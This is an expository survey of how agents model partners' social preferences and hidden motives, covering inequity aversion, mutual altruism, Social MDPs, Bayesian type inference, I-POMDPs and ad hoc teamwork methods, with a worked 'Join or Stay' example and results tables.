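In Join or Stay, an inequity-averse Ben who thinks Ana will join with probability q should join if q ≥ (1 + α)/(2 + α + β). With α = 1 and β = 0, he needs a two-thirds chance that Ana will join, because joining alone would leave him 2 points behind. With α = 0 and β = 1, a one-third chance is enough, because he would dislike coming out ahead by letting Ana join alone. If he minds being behind more than being ahead, he is more cautious than a selfish agent, even though he bears Ana no ill will.

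### When each values the other's whole objective

Ana may care about how satisfied Ben is overall, and part of his satisfaction may come from hers. Each agent's objective then contains the other's full objective:

u₁ = r₁ + a u₂

u₂ = r₂ + a u₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

u₁ = (r₁ + a r₂) / (1 − a²)

and u₂ = (r₂ + a r₁)/(1 − a²) in the same way. If a = 0.5, r₁ = 4 and r₂ = 0, the answers are 4/0.75 = 5.33 and 2/0.75 = 2.67. The first agent's 4 points please the second by 2, which pleases the first by 1 more, which pleases the second by another 0.5, and so on. The echoes shrink by half each time and add up to the same totals.

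If the agents valued only each other's own rewards, their objectives would be 4 and 2. The echoes multiply both by 4/3, which changes no decision, because the choice that maximises a number also maximises 4/3 of it. With unequal weights, both objectives are divided by one minus the product of the two weights. As long as that product is below one, the two agents choose as they would with ordinary linked rewards, so Ben's threshold is still −1/2.

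As the product of the weights approaches one, the objectives become very sensitive to small changes in the weights. With a = 0.9, the same rewards of 4 and 0 produce objectives of 21.1 and 18.9. The first agent's objective is 101 with a = 0.98 and 201 with a = 0.99, so an error of 0.01 in an estimated weight can double it. When the product is exactly one, a solution may not exist. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) repeats an example from the economist David Pearce in which each person's utility is the other's plus one, so no pair of numbers satisfies both equations.

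When the product is above one, the equations have a solution again, but an absurd one. With a = 2, the formula gives u₁ = −(r₁ + 2r₂)/3, so two people who care strongly about each other would be happier if both received smaller rewards. The solution no longer matches any process by which they could affect each other, because if one of them lost a point, the other would lose 2, the first would then lose 4 more, and the losses would keep growing.

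One way to rule this out is to make each person's weights add up to one. In *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, Simon, Saari and Keller (2020) write the first person's objective as V₁ = α₁v₁ + (1 − α₁)V₂, where v₁ is that person's private value and V₂ is the second person's objective, defined in the same way. This has a sensible solution unless both people ignore their private values completely. With α = 0.5 for both, each puts two-thirds of the weight on their own private value and one-third on the other's, so even very altruistic people can disagree about what to do.

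Bell and Keeney had earlier objected that such models count the same benefit twice, since Ana enjoys her meal and then enjoys Ben's pleasure at her enjoyment. Simon and colleagues reply that one can solve the equations directly for mutually consistent values, without adding up these repeated effects. For two people with fixed weights, the dispute matters little, because the repeated effects change only how much weight each person ends up putting on the other, and anyone using such a model has to estimate that anyway.

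With three or more agents, valuing others' whole objectives rather than just their rewards can change behaviour. If u is the vector of objectives, r is the vector of rewards and A is the matrix of weights with zeros on its diagonal, then u = r + Au. The solution is u = (I − A)⁻¹ r, where I is the identity matrix. Suppose Ana has a weight of −0.5 on Ben, Ben has a weight of −0.5 on Carla, and all other weights are zero. Ana's objective is then r_A − 0.5 r_B + 0.25 r_C. She wants Carla to do well, despite placing no direct weight on her, because Carla's reward lowers Ben's objective.

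The solution also has to be stable. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) analyses the problem using the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. A sufficient condition from that theory is that each agent's weights on the others, ignoring their signs, add up to less than one.

A theorem by Ray and Vohra might suggest that enough mutual concern could remove the bad equilibrium from Join or Stay. They consider games in which each player's payoff depends on that player's own action and on the other players' payoffs, but not directly on the others' actions. If payoffs respond to one another continuously and this feedback always settles on one set of values, every equilibrium is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. This holds whether the players love or hate each other.

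Mutual staying is not Pareto optimal, so Join or Stay must violate one of the theorem's conditions. We can check this by writing Ana's payoff as a function of her action and Ben's payoff. If she stays, her payoff is always 2. If she joins, it must be 4 when Ben's payoff is 4 and 0 when his is 2, and the straight line through those points is 2u_B − 4. When both join, each payoff moves two points for every point the other moves, so the product of the two slopes is four and the echoes grow without limit. A curve that levels off far from these points would stop that growth, but it would also create a second pair of payoffs that fits the equations. The theorem doesn't solve the coordination problem here, because the problem comes from what Ben's action does to Ana's work, and caring about each other's payoffs doesn't change that.

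### Attitudes that respond to the partner's attitude

People tend to be kinder to those they think are kind. Levine builds this into the reward weight. Each player i has a private coefficient cᵢ between −1 and 1, and the weight i puts on j is

aᵢⱼ = (cᵢ + λcⱼ) / (1 + λ)

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a player responds to the other's coefficient. Players draw their coefficients from a distribution that everybody knows, so this is a Bayesian game. Actions matter twice in it: they change the payoffs, and they show the other player something about one's coefficient.

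Levine estimated the distribution from *ultimatum games* that other researchers had run in four countries. One player demands a share of $10, and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so a selfish second player should accept any positive amount. Levine pooled 130 demands from the final rounds, when players had experience, and grouped them:

| Demand | Share of players | Accepted |
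|---|---|---|
| About $5 | 28% | 100% |
| About $6 | 52% | 82% |
| About $7 or more | 20% | 65% |

Fixed weights cannot explain both the demands and the rejections. Levine assumes three types of player, one for each demand. To match the acceptance rates, the middle type must be indifferent between accepting and rejecting a $7 demand. If weights are fixed (λ = 0), this requires 3 + 7c = 0, so the middle type's weight on the other player's payoff is c = −3/7. The middle type demands $6, but a player with this weight would do better demanding $7, with an expected utility of 3.71 rather than 3.43.

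If λ is positive, the middle type can be milder. A demand of $7 marks the other player as spiteful, and the middle type's weight on that player falls. The data allow a range of values, and Levine works with λ = 0.45 and coefficients of −0.9, −0.22 and 0.29. These imply the following weights:

| Player's type | On a spiteful partner | On a middle partner | On an altruistic partner |
|---|---|---|---|
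| Spiteful (20%) | −0.90 | −0.69 | −0.53 |
| Middle (52%) | −0.43 | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Altruistic (28%) | −0.08 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The spiteful type is below the −1/2 threshold with every partner, and the other two types are always above it. Suppose Ana cares only about her own payoff, and Ben comes from this population and treats her coefficient as zero. His weight on her payoff is then −0.62, −0.15 or 0.20, depending on his type. If he expects her to join, he joins with probability 0.8, so joining is worth 3.2 to her and both players' expectations are correct. Nearly three-quarters of this population have negative coefficients, but most of them would still be reliable partners on the bid.

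The altruists' coefficient comes from a different experiment, a *centipede game*, in which two players take turns either taking most of a pot of money or passing and letting it double. At the last move, passing costs the player $1.60 and gives the other $5.60. About 18 percent of the players who reached that move passed. Levine takes this to mean that altruists were indifferent, which puts their coefficient at 1.60/5.60, or 0.29. The model then accounted for earlier moves well, with no parameters left to adjust. Players lost an average of 1.5 cents per game relative to the best choices under the model, compared with 14.5 cents when everyone was assumed to be selfish.

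The model did worse in other games. Because every weight is below one, it implies that nobody would give money to a stranger who has no move to make, but people do. Players showed very little spite in a four-player experiment that allowed it. Levine himself finds it surprising that a fifth of players would pay up to 90 cents to cost someone like themselves a dollar.

Inequity aversion explains the rejections without such malice. If each dollar of being behind bothers a player as much as losing α dollars, a player offered $3 against the other's $7 should refuse when 3 − 4α is negative, which happens when α is above 0.75. Fehr and Schmidt (2020) survey the experiments and find overwhelming evidence that many people are not purely selfish. They also describe studies that test competing theories of fairness against one another. A refusal alone doesn't show whether a player acted out of spite,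 a dislike of being behind, or retaliation against a greedy partner, and these motives lead to different behaviour in the next game.

### Social MDPs

A robot has to choose actions over many steps, and a partner's attitude may be directed at the robot's own attitude. *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues, 2021) extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of one agent that sees the full state. In the paper's *Social MDP*, agent i has a physical goal, such as moving a log to a building site, and a social goal toward agent j. Agent i's reward is the sum of the rewards for these two goals, minus a penalty for moving.

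They define the model level by level:

- At level 0, an agent has only a physical goal, and the model is an ordinary MDP.
- At level 1, it has a social goal too, but assumes that its partner has only a physical one.
- At level 2, it assumes that its partner is a level-1 agent with a social goal of its own.

Because each level refers only to the one below, the calculation always ends. In an earlier version of the model, the social goal was the partner's estimated reward times a coefficient. With coefficients of 0.5 and own rewards of 4 and 0, the first agent's objective is 4 at level 1, 5 at level 2 and 5.25 at level 4. The levels therefore repeat the back-and-forth adjustments of the circular model, but stop at a chosen depth. Tejwani and colleagues note that level 1 of that version is equivalent to Levine's model. However, a level-1 agent thinks its partner has no attitudes, so the part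 of Levine's model that responds to the partner's attitudes has nothing to respond to.

A single coefficient can express only helping and hindering. The extended model has five kinds of interaction, taken from microsociology, the study of face-to-face encounters. In the table, rᵢ and rⱼ are the rewards for the two agents' physical goals, and Rⱼ is the partner's full reward one level down. Agent i has to estimate both rⱼ and Rⱼ.

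| What agent i seeks | Added to its reward at level 1 | Added at level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | rⱼ | Rⱼ |
| Conflict | −rⱼ | −Rⱼ |
| Competition | −rⱼ | Rⱼ if j seeks cooperation or exchange; −Rⱼ if j seeks conflict or competition; if j seeks coercion, Rⱼ when their physical goals match and −Rⱼ when they differ |
| Coercion | rᵢ | rᵢ + Rⱼ if j seeks cooperation or exchange; rᵢ − Rⱼ if j seeks conflict or coercion |
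| Exchange | Not possible | n·rⱼ + Rⱼ, with n small and positive, if j also seeks exchange |

For the last three, what agent i wants for its partner depends on what it thinks the partner wants for it, as in Levine's model. The definitions are debatable because an agent that "competes" with a cooperative partner adds the partner's reward to its own, which is also the definition of cooperation.

To use the table, the agent has to work out its partner's goals. It starts by treating every combination of physical and social goal as equally likely. For each combination, it solves the partner's problem one level down to find how likely each action would be, assuming that the partner usually but not always picks the best one. After each of the partner's moves, it raises the probability of the combinations that made that move likely.

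Tejwani and colleagues tested this on a ten-by-ten grid with two robots, an axe, a log, a water bucket and two destinations. The robots had the same or different physical goals, and each had one of the five social goals or none, which gives 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 scenarios. Twelve people watched a video of each scenario and rated which interaction it showed. The model's confidence in each interaction correlated with theirs at 0.78.

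| | Correct interaction, all types | Competition only |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 82% | 62% |
| Extended Social MDP | 73% | 47% |
| Inverse planning, an earlier method | 46% | 26% |
| Cue-based model | 25% | 13% |

The comparison is biased towards the Social MDP, because the same model produced the behaviour in the videos. The human judgements are better evidence, since people who knew nothing about the reward table usually recognised the intended interaction. They found competition hardest to recognise, perhaps because its definition overlaps with the others. Both robots also saw the whole grid. An agent that misses some of its partner's moves, or doesn't know what its partner can see, could easily mistake a lack of information for hostility.

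### Valuing a reward that one cannot see

All these formulas contain the partner's reward, which an agent in the real world rarely observes. Ana may see that Ben got the afternoon off without knowing what it was worth to him. In simulations, researchers have usually just given each agent the others' rewards. Mohamed and colleagues withhold them. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next, then applies the same model to its partner's experience:

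r̂ᵢⱼ = fᵢ(oⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ′)

Here oⱼ and oⱼ′ are the partner's observations before and after its action aⱼ, and r̂ᵢⱼ is the reward that agent i would expect in the partner's place. Agent i keeps a running total of these estimates for each partner, giving less weight to older ones, and uses the totals in a social preference such as benevolence or inequity aversion.

Agent i can use the estimates in two ways when it learns. It can add the social term to its reward, or it can leave the reward unchanged and give more weight in its policy updates to actions that came with good outcomes for others. If it changes the reward, it can also add a look-ahead term, which is the value it would expect from being in its partner's new position.

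The three test environments each require a different sacrifice:

- In Escape Room, at least three of five agents must pull a lever at a cost of 1 each so that those at the door can earn 10 each. The best possible total is 17.
- In Clean Up, five agents earn 1 per apple, but apples stop growing unless somebody cleans the river, which pays nothing.
- In Commons Harvest, seven agents must leave some apples uneaten so that more will grow. An agent can also fire a beam that costs it 1 and its target 50.

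The table gives average results over eight training runs. The benevolent agents with estimates use the policy-update version, and the inequity-averse ones use the reward version with look-ahead.

| Agents | Escape Room, total | Clean Up, total | Clean Up, poorest agent | Commons Harvest, total | Commons Harvest, poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
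| Benevolent, estimates | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 8.5 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |

Agents that never saw one another's rewards learned to cooperate in all three environments. In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents did better with estimates of others' rewards than with the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that, with true rewards, an agent that has just eaten appears much better off than one that is cleaning, so an agent that dislikes being better off stops eating. The look-ahead in the estimates corrects this by crediting the cleaner with apples that will soon grow. In Commons Harvest, inequity-averse agents with true rewards had a reason to fire at anyone who was better off, and their results varied enormously between runs.

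The more even division among benevolent agents probably has little to do with the estimates. When Mohamed and colleagues put the same estimates into the reward instead of the policy update, benevolent agents in Clean Up produced 1,512 apples, and the poorest again got none. Some agents did all the cleaning while others ate.

Escape Room has a similar problem, because the same agents give up reward to pull the lever in every episode. When each agent kept a long-term record of who had been ahead and discounted its own gains accordingly, the agents shared the burden more evenly, but the group's total reward was about a quarter below the best possible. The agents now had an incentive to take turns but no way to agree on whose turn it was. Exactly three of the five pulled the lever at the first step 18 percent of the time, as often as if each had decided independently.

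To test partial observability, Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to the 15-by-15 grid of squares around it and retrained all the agents for longer. Benevolent agents using the policy-update version still produced about 1,280 apples in Clean Up, and 1,725 when they had memory. Inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead and no memory produced none.

The failure came from the look-ahead, not from the reward estimates, whose correlation with the true rewards stayed at 0.98 or higher. Without the look-ahead, the inequity-averse agents recovered slightly, to 111 apples. Agents that knew the true rewards produced 573 apples without the look-ahead and none with it. Although the look-ahead had made inequity aversion work when agents had a full view, an agent with a partial view had to judge its partner's prospects from a small window onto an unfamiliar part of the map. It saw gaps between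 their prospects that didn't exist, and stopped eating to close them.

This is a milder form of partial observability than Ana's. During training, every agent receives its partners' observations and actions but not their rewards, whereas Ana didn't hear Ben's phone call.

The method also assumes that all agents value the same events equally. In one test, two of the five agents in Clean Up valued an apple at 2 instead of 1, so the others' estimates of their rewards were wrong. The poorest agent still did better than when agents saw the true rewards (101 against 1 with benevolence, and 224 against 117 with inequity aversion). But no group gave more apples to the agents that valued them more, even when the agents could see the difference. The experiment therefore cannot show whether assuming that others share its preferences would mislead an agent that did try to act on theirs.

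Self-reference estimates a partner's own reward, but not the partner's attitude. In Join or Stay, Ana could correctly work out that Ben receives 2 when she joins and he stays. But he receives 2 whether he stayed to hurt her or because he doubted that she would join, so she has to use his choices to infer how much weight he puts on her reward.

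## Inferring a partner's motives from incomplete evidence

Ben's choices are weak evidence of what he wants. At least four things could make him stay:

| Cause | In Ben's case | What would get him to join |
|---|---|---|
| Reward type | He gives her reward a weight of −1 and expects her to join | A large enough bonus for the bid |
| Behaviour type | He never does joint work in his first week with a colleague | Waiting a week |
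| Capability | He cannot open the client's files | Access to the files |
| Mistake | He meant to join but misread the date | Probably nothing, since he will join next time |

A reward type describes what Ben wants, while a *behaviour type* describes how he acts. *Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning for Type-Based Reasoning in Large Partially Observable Environments* (Schwartz and Kurniawati) defines a type as a policy, which makes it a behaviour type. One reward type can produce several behaviours, and several reward types can produce the same behaviour.

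The causes lead to different behavior when circumstances change. Suppose the company raises Ben's payoff from a joint bid from 4 to 8. With a weight of −1, he now gets 8 − 4 = 4 from joining a partner who joins and 2 from staying, so he joins despite his ill will. If instead he cannot open the files, he still stays. A record of how often he stayed before the change would not distinguish the two cases.

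### Bayes' rule when the partner's actions are hidden

Under Bayes' rule, an explanation gains probability to the extent that it predicted the evidence better than its rivals did. Ana's explanations have to cover Ben's type θ, the state s and his history h, because his action depends on what he has seen. If b is her belief before the latest step and b′ her belief after it, then

b′(s′, θ, h′) ∝ Σₛ b(s, θ, h) · π_θ(a_B | h) · P(s′, o_A, o_B | s, a_A, a_B)

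Here π_θ(a_B | h) is the probability that type θ takes action a_B after history h, and P is the transition function of the POSG. The new history h′ is h with Ben's action and observation added. The sign ∝ means Ana divides the results by their total so they add up to one. Her own observation o_A is her only new evidence, so she has to consider every action Ben might have taken and every observation he might have received. To get the probability of a type, she adds up b′ over all states and histories.

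In Join or Stay the sum is short. Suppose a colleague reports Ben's last action to Ana each week, and each report is right with probability 0.8. As before, a friendly Ben always joins and a hostile one always stays. If Ana starts with probability p that he is friendly, a report of Stay changes it to

0.2p / (0.2p + 0.8(1 − p))

| Prior chance that Ben is friendly | After a report of Stay | After a report of Join | What the report adds to her next payoff, on average |
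|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0 |

A report of Stay divides the odds that Ben is friendly by four, and a report of Join multiplies them by four. Ana should join only if the odds are at least even. One report of Stay should therefore stop her from joining the next week if her prior was below 0.8, which is odds of four to one. With a prior of 0.9 she should still join after one report of Stay, but a second in a row would lower her probability that Ben is friendly to 0.36. The last column is zero wherever she would make the same choice after either report.

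More generally, if reports are right with probability c and she needs a probability t of friendliness to join, one bad report should stop her when her prior is below

ct / (ct + (1 − c)(1 − t))

In Garrido-Merchán's stag hunt, where t is two-thirds, the limit rises to 0.89. Allowing for mistakes hardly changes the limit. In Join or Stay, if a friendly Ben fails to join one week in ten, it moves only from 0.80 to 0.79, because a report of Stay is weaker evidence against him but joining him is also worth less.

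Skipping a week is much less drastic than ending the partnership. Over ten weeks with a friendly partner, the chance of at least one false report of Stay is 89 percent, so an agent that quit for good at the first one would lose most of its friendly partners. If Ana's probability that Ben is friendly falls from 0.7 to 0.37, the next report of Join brings it back to 0.7. This recovery depends on Ben behaving the same way while she sits out. If even a friendly Ben gives up once she stops joining, both types stay from then on, and further reports can't help her tell them apart.

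### Harsanyi-Bellman ad hoc coordination

Harsanyi's chance move gives each player a type, but planning against those types over many steps requires a richer model. In *Utilising Policy Types for Effective Ad Hoc Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, Albrecht (2015) uses a *stochastic Bayesian game*, which combines Harsanyi's types with a state that changes as the players act. An unknown distribution assigns the types, and each type is a complete rule of behaviour. The *ad hoc coordination problem* is to do well in such a game quickly, with many kinds of partner and no prior arrangement.

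Albrecht and Subramanian Ramamoorthy's method for this problem is Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, or HBA. The agent starts from a set of hypothesised types, compares their predictions with the partner's observed actions, and plans its own actions against the types in proportion to their probabilities. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, derive an equation for the best plan that closely resembles HBA's rule:

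V(s, b) = max E[R(s, a) + γV(s′, b′)]

V(s, b) is the value of being in state s with belief b about the partner. The agent picks the action that maximises the expected reward now plus the value of the next state and belief, discounted by a factor γ below one. Because this future value depends on the next belief, b′, the agent counts what it will learn as part of an action's value.

Suppose two weeks remain and Ana gets a report only if she joins, but the report is always right. If she treats her belief as fixed, she joins only when p is at least one-half. If she plans to use what she learns, joining in the first week is worth 4p that week and 4p + 2(1 − p) in the second, when she joins again only if her partner is a friend. The total, 6p + 2, exceeds the 4 she gets from staying twice if p is above one-third. At p = 0.4, an agent with a fixed belief never joins, so it doesn't find out that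 it should have. Zhu and Lin point out that planners that hold the belief fixed are easier to compute but suboptimal for this reason.

How the agent combines its evidence depends on whether its partner's type can change. Multiplying the probabilities of successive actions, as Ana does, suits a partner that keeps one type. If Ben is friendly in some weeks and hostile in others, and Ana sees six Joins and four Stays without error, multiplying gives both types a probability of zero. Albrecht also analyses a rule that adds the probabilities. From equal priors, it would give her a mixture of 60 percent friendly and 40 percent hostile. He gives conditions under which each rule's beliefs converge to the true distribution of types. Before they converge, the prior can have a large effect on long-term performance, and planning further ahead can make that effect smaller or larger.

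### When the true type is missing

Albrecht's convergence results apply to an agent whose set of candidate types includes the true ones. Suppose Ana considers only two types for Ben, one who always joins and one who always stays, but Ben actually copies what she did the week before. If she starts by joining, he joins too, and she becomes sure that he is friendly. She is wrong about his rule but still earns 4 a week. If she starts by staying, he stays too, and she becomes equally sure that he is hostile. She then earns 2 a week indefinitely, because nothing she observes contradicts her belief.

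Albrecht shows that, under certain relations between the hypothesised types and the true ones, HBA is still guaranteed to complete its task. An agent cannot always know whether those relations hold, so he adds a statistical test that lets it reject its whole hypothesis during the interaction. Bayes' rule cannot do this, because it only divides belief among the types in the set. If Ana receives five reports of Join and five of Stay, they cancel and her belief returns to her prior. But a partner who always joins would produce five or fewer reports of Join in ten only about 3 percent of the time, and the same is true of Stay for a partner who always stays, so she has good reason to think that Ben is neither. The test would not help her if Ben were copying, because he would then behave exactly as one of her types predicts.

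A type that is nearly right should do less damage. Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents*, prove a bound for an assistant that serves a user of unknown type. The type covers both the user's preferences, which become the assistant's reward, and the user's behaviour. If the assistant uses the best policy for a type at distance ε from the true one, it loses at most

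εαr_max / (1 − γ) + I√(2βε) · r_max / (1 − γ)²

compared with knowing the type. Here r_max is the largest possible reward, α and β measure how fast the user's preferences and behaviour change with the type, and I measures how much the user affects what happens next. With γ = 0.9, α = β = r_max = 1, I = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 2.2 out of a possible 10. Most of it comes from the second term, which shrinks slowly, since halving it requires an estimate four times as accurate.

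The bound requires behaviour to change gradually with the type, but Ben's changes abruptly. If he is sure that Ana will join, he joins with a weight of −0.49 and stays with a weight of −0.51. No finite β allows such an abrupt change, so Ana can lose everything she hoped to gain from joining if she is even slightly wrong about his weight. The bound can apply to a partner that chooses somewhat randomly but is more likely to choose better actions, as in the example Ghosh and colleagues give.

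### Interactive POMDPs

A partner's action also depends on its beliefs, so an agent that wants to infer motives may have to infer beliefs at the same time. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) introduced the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), in which an agent keeps a belief over *interactive states*. Each interactive state combines a state of the world with a model of the other agent. A model that treats the other agent as rational consists of that agent's belief and a *frame*, which contains its possible actions, its observations, its reward function, and how it thinks the world works. The other agent's belief may itself include models of the first agent, down to a fixed depth.

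After each step, the agent uses each of its models of the other agent to work out what the other would have done, what the other would then have observed, and how the other's belief would have changed. The agent then raises the probability of the models that best predicted its own observation. It can do this without seeing the other's actions.

Suppose Ana thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Ben is selfish and a 20 percent chance that his weight is −0.75, in which case he never joins. She also thinks he is equally likely to trust her to join or to doubt it, whatever his weight. A selfish Ben joins only if he trusts her. After one report of Stay:

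| Ben is | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish and trusting | 40% | 14% |
| Selfish and doubtful | 40% | 57% |
| Hostile | 20% | 29% |

Ana's estimate of the chance that Ben is selfish falls only from 80 to 71 percent, because his doubts about her explain much of the evidence. If she had assumed that he trusted her, the same report would have lowered it to 50 percent. Allowing for his doubts also affects what she should do next. Joining without telling him is worth about 0.6 to her, and staying is worth 2, but joining is worth 2.9 if she can persuade a doubtful Ben that she will join.

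As defined in 2005, I-POMDPs let agents reason about one another's reward functions, because the reward function is part of the frame and an agent can be uncertain about the frame. The linked reward r_B + a r_A also fits, because it depends only on the state and the joint action. Ana can use one frame for each weight she considers possible. Tejwani and colleagues, whose Social MDPs build on I-POMDPs, mistakenly write that I-POMDPs do not allow this reasoning and so cannot represent social interactions. The misunderstanding may come from the 2005 paper's worked example, in which two agents have to avoid a tiger behind one of two doors, and each knows the other's frame and is uncertain only about its beliefs. Social MDPs do contribute a set of ready-made social goals, which a user of I-POMDPs would have to write.

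Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues make a similar mistake in *Making Friends in the Dark* when they write that I-POMDPs assume a single reward function for all teammates.

In practice, the obstacle is computation, because the set of possible beliefs about beliefs is enormous and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of steps. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, approximate the belief at each level of the hierarchy with a sample of guesses, called particles. This reduces the difficulty of handling nested beliefs but not the growth in the number of policies.

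### BAPOSGMCP

Schwartz and Kurniawati handle much larger games by leaving out the recursive reasoning. Their method, BAPOSGMCP (Bayes-Adaptive Partially Observable Stochastic Game Monte-Carlo Planning), assumes that the partner follows one of a known set of fixed policies, with known prior probabilities. It also needs a simulator of the game. Each particle is a guess at the state, the partner's policy and everybody's history. At every real step, the planner does the following:

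1. It draws a particle from its belief and starts a simulated game there.
2. It chooses its own simulated action a after history h by the highest value of Q(h, a) + C·W(h, a)·√N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the average result of that action so far, N counts visits, W is an initial guess at how good the action is, and C sets how much to explore. The formula favours actions that have done well, look promising or have had few trials.
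3. It draws the partner's action from the policy and history in the particle, and the simulator returns the next state, observations and rewards.
4. When the simulated game reaches a history that is new to the search, the planner estimates what the rest is worth and updates Q and N along the way.
5. After a set number of simulations, it takes the action it tried most often.
6. It keeps the particles that match the real observation it then receives, and adds new ones.

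The initial guess in the second step comes from a *meta-policy*. Before the search, Schwartz and Kurniawati play the known policies against one another and record the scores. During the search, the planner mixes the policies, usually giving more weight to those that scored well against the partner in the particle.

The last step applies Bayes' rule by elimination. If Ana has 1,000 particles and a prior of 0.7, Ben is friendly in 700 of them. She simulates a report for each particle and keeps the particles that produce Stay, about 140 friendly and 240 hostile, so the share of friendly particles is again 0.37. After five such reports in a row, she would expect less than one friendly particle to remain. Without any, no later evidence could restore her trust, so the planner has to add new particles.

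Schwartz and Kurniawati tested the method in four grid worlds, the largest with four agents and about 10¹⁴ states. With enough simulations, it did at least as well as every simpler version, and in a driving game and a pursuit game it approached the score of an agent that knew the partner's policy. Adding a belief to the meta-policy without search greatly improved performance in a cooperative hunting game, but in the driving, pursuit and foraging games it did not help and sometimes hurt.

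On average, the planner did not become certain of the partner's type in any of the games. In the foraging game it made no progress toward identifying the type, but it still predicted the partner's actions fairly well, probably because the four types behaved almost identically. Such predictions may be enough for choosing the next move, but they would not be if two types with different motives behaved alike until the stakes changed.

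The tests do not show whether the method can detect ill will. The other agent was always an opponent in the pursuit game and always a teammate in the hunting game, so the planner only had to infer how that agent played. Schwartz and Kurniawati did not test partners from outside the known set.

### Teammates whose actions stay out of sight

Research on *ad hoc teamwork* studies how an agent can join a team it has never practised with. Many methods identify the team from its actions, but ATPO, the method in *Making Friends in the Dark*, works without observing the teammates' actions, the full state or any rewards. It needs a library of models that experts have to write in advance. Each model describes one combination of team and task as a single-agent problem, treating the teammates' behaviour as part of how the environment changes.

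If p(k) is the probability of model k, then after taking action a and observing z the agent computes

p′(k) ∝ p(k) Σ O_k(z | y, a) · P_k(y | x, a) · b_k(x), summed over states x and y

where b_k(x) is the probability of state x if model k is right, P_k gives the chance of moving from x to y, and O_k gives the chance of then observing z. A teammate's hidden action matters only through its effect on the next state.

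Ribeiro and colleagues ran ATPO in eleven settings. On average, the right model became the most probable after 5 steps and reached a probability of about 90 percent after 20. The table compares ATPO's average rewards in five of the settings with those of an agent that knows the right model, one that picks a model from the library at random at every step, and one that acts at random.

| Setting | What varied | Knows the model | ATPO | Random model | Random actions |
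|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | Task | 93.4 | 86.5 | 39.9 | 5.9 |
| Pursuit | Task | 88.0 | 82.6 | 47.6 | 14.6 |
| Pursuit | Teammate | 87.0 | 86.4 | 81.3 | −7.7 |
| Overcooked, a cooking game | Teammate | 39.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | −46.8 |
| MIT, a map with walls | Task | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.8 | −71.4 |

Ribeiro and colleagues emphasise that ATPO closed at least 84 percent of the performance gap between an agent acting at random and one with full information. But on the MIT map and in Overcooked, an agent that picked models blindly did as well as ATPO or slightly better. In both settings where only the teammate varied, identifying the right teammate made little difference. The large gains came from working out the team's goal. This is encouraging for inferring aims, although all these teams wanted the newcomer to succeed.

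ATPO acts by mixing the best policy for each model in proportion to that model's probability. In Join or Stay, with a 37 percent chance that Ben is friendly, it would join 37 percent of the time and get 1.8 on average, less than the 2 from always staying. A planner that weighed the payoffs would do better, and unlike ATPO, it could also choose an action to learn from it.

The library approach limits ATPO to fairly small worlds, and computing the best policy for a single model took up to 12 hours. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) replaces the models with a neural network that has a memory. The agent first practises with each known team and task, recording only its own observations and actions. The network then learns to identify the team and task from such a record, and its output replaces ATPO's belief. RecBayes worked in foraging and hunting games with up to 970,200 states,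 where the agent saw only the 5-by-5 grid of squares around it.

By the end of the episodes, it had identified every team and task correctly. On a scale from 0 for random actions to 1 for an original team member, one version scored at least 0.9 in 10 of the 12 experiments and the other did so in 11. The scale makes scores look high because random agents are extremely slow. In the larger foraging game with an unknown task, the better version scored 0.94 but took 34 steps on average, while the original team needed 9. An agent trained the same way but told the task in advance took 22, so some of the delay came from the learned policies and some from not knowing the task. In a short task, identifying a partner can account for most of the delay.

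### Partners with goals of their own

Research on ad hoc teamwork usually assumes that an agent joining a team wants the same thing as the team. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) drops this assumption. Each agent has its own set of goals, such as collecting apples or plums, and some goals require two agents. A goal is worth pursuing if it rewards the agent and either can be achieved alone or is shared by the partner. An agent can therefore cooperate too much, by pursuing a two-agent goal that its partner does not share, or too little, by ignoring one that its partner does share.

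The GRILL method separates choosing a goal from reaching it. It uses reinforcement learning to teach an agent which goal to choose, and imitation of recorded behaviour to teach it how to reach that goal. A variant called GRILL-M also learns to predict the partner's actions. In one of the two test games, two agents could earn 1 each by meeting in a corner they both valued, or an agent could earn 0.2 alone in the centre. When the partner shared none of its goals, an agent trained by a standard reinforcement learning method went to the centre less than 30 percent of the time. Otherwise it waited in a corner, where the partner had no reason to go.

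GRILL earned more than the three methods it was compared with in both games. In the harder game, which involved collecting fruit, it chose worthwhile goals over 90 percent of the time, but it passed up joint goals slightly more often than the other methods did. Agents could see the whole grid, and each also received a noisy signal of its partner's goals. Modelling the partner, as GRILL-M does, helped more when the partner's motives were harder to see. In the fruit game, GRILL-M earned 5.5 percent more than GRILL with a clear signal, 95 percent more with a very noisy one, and 143 percent more with no signal.

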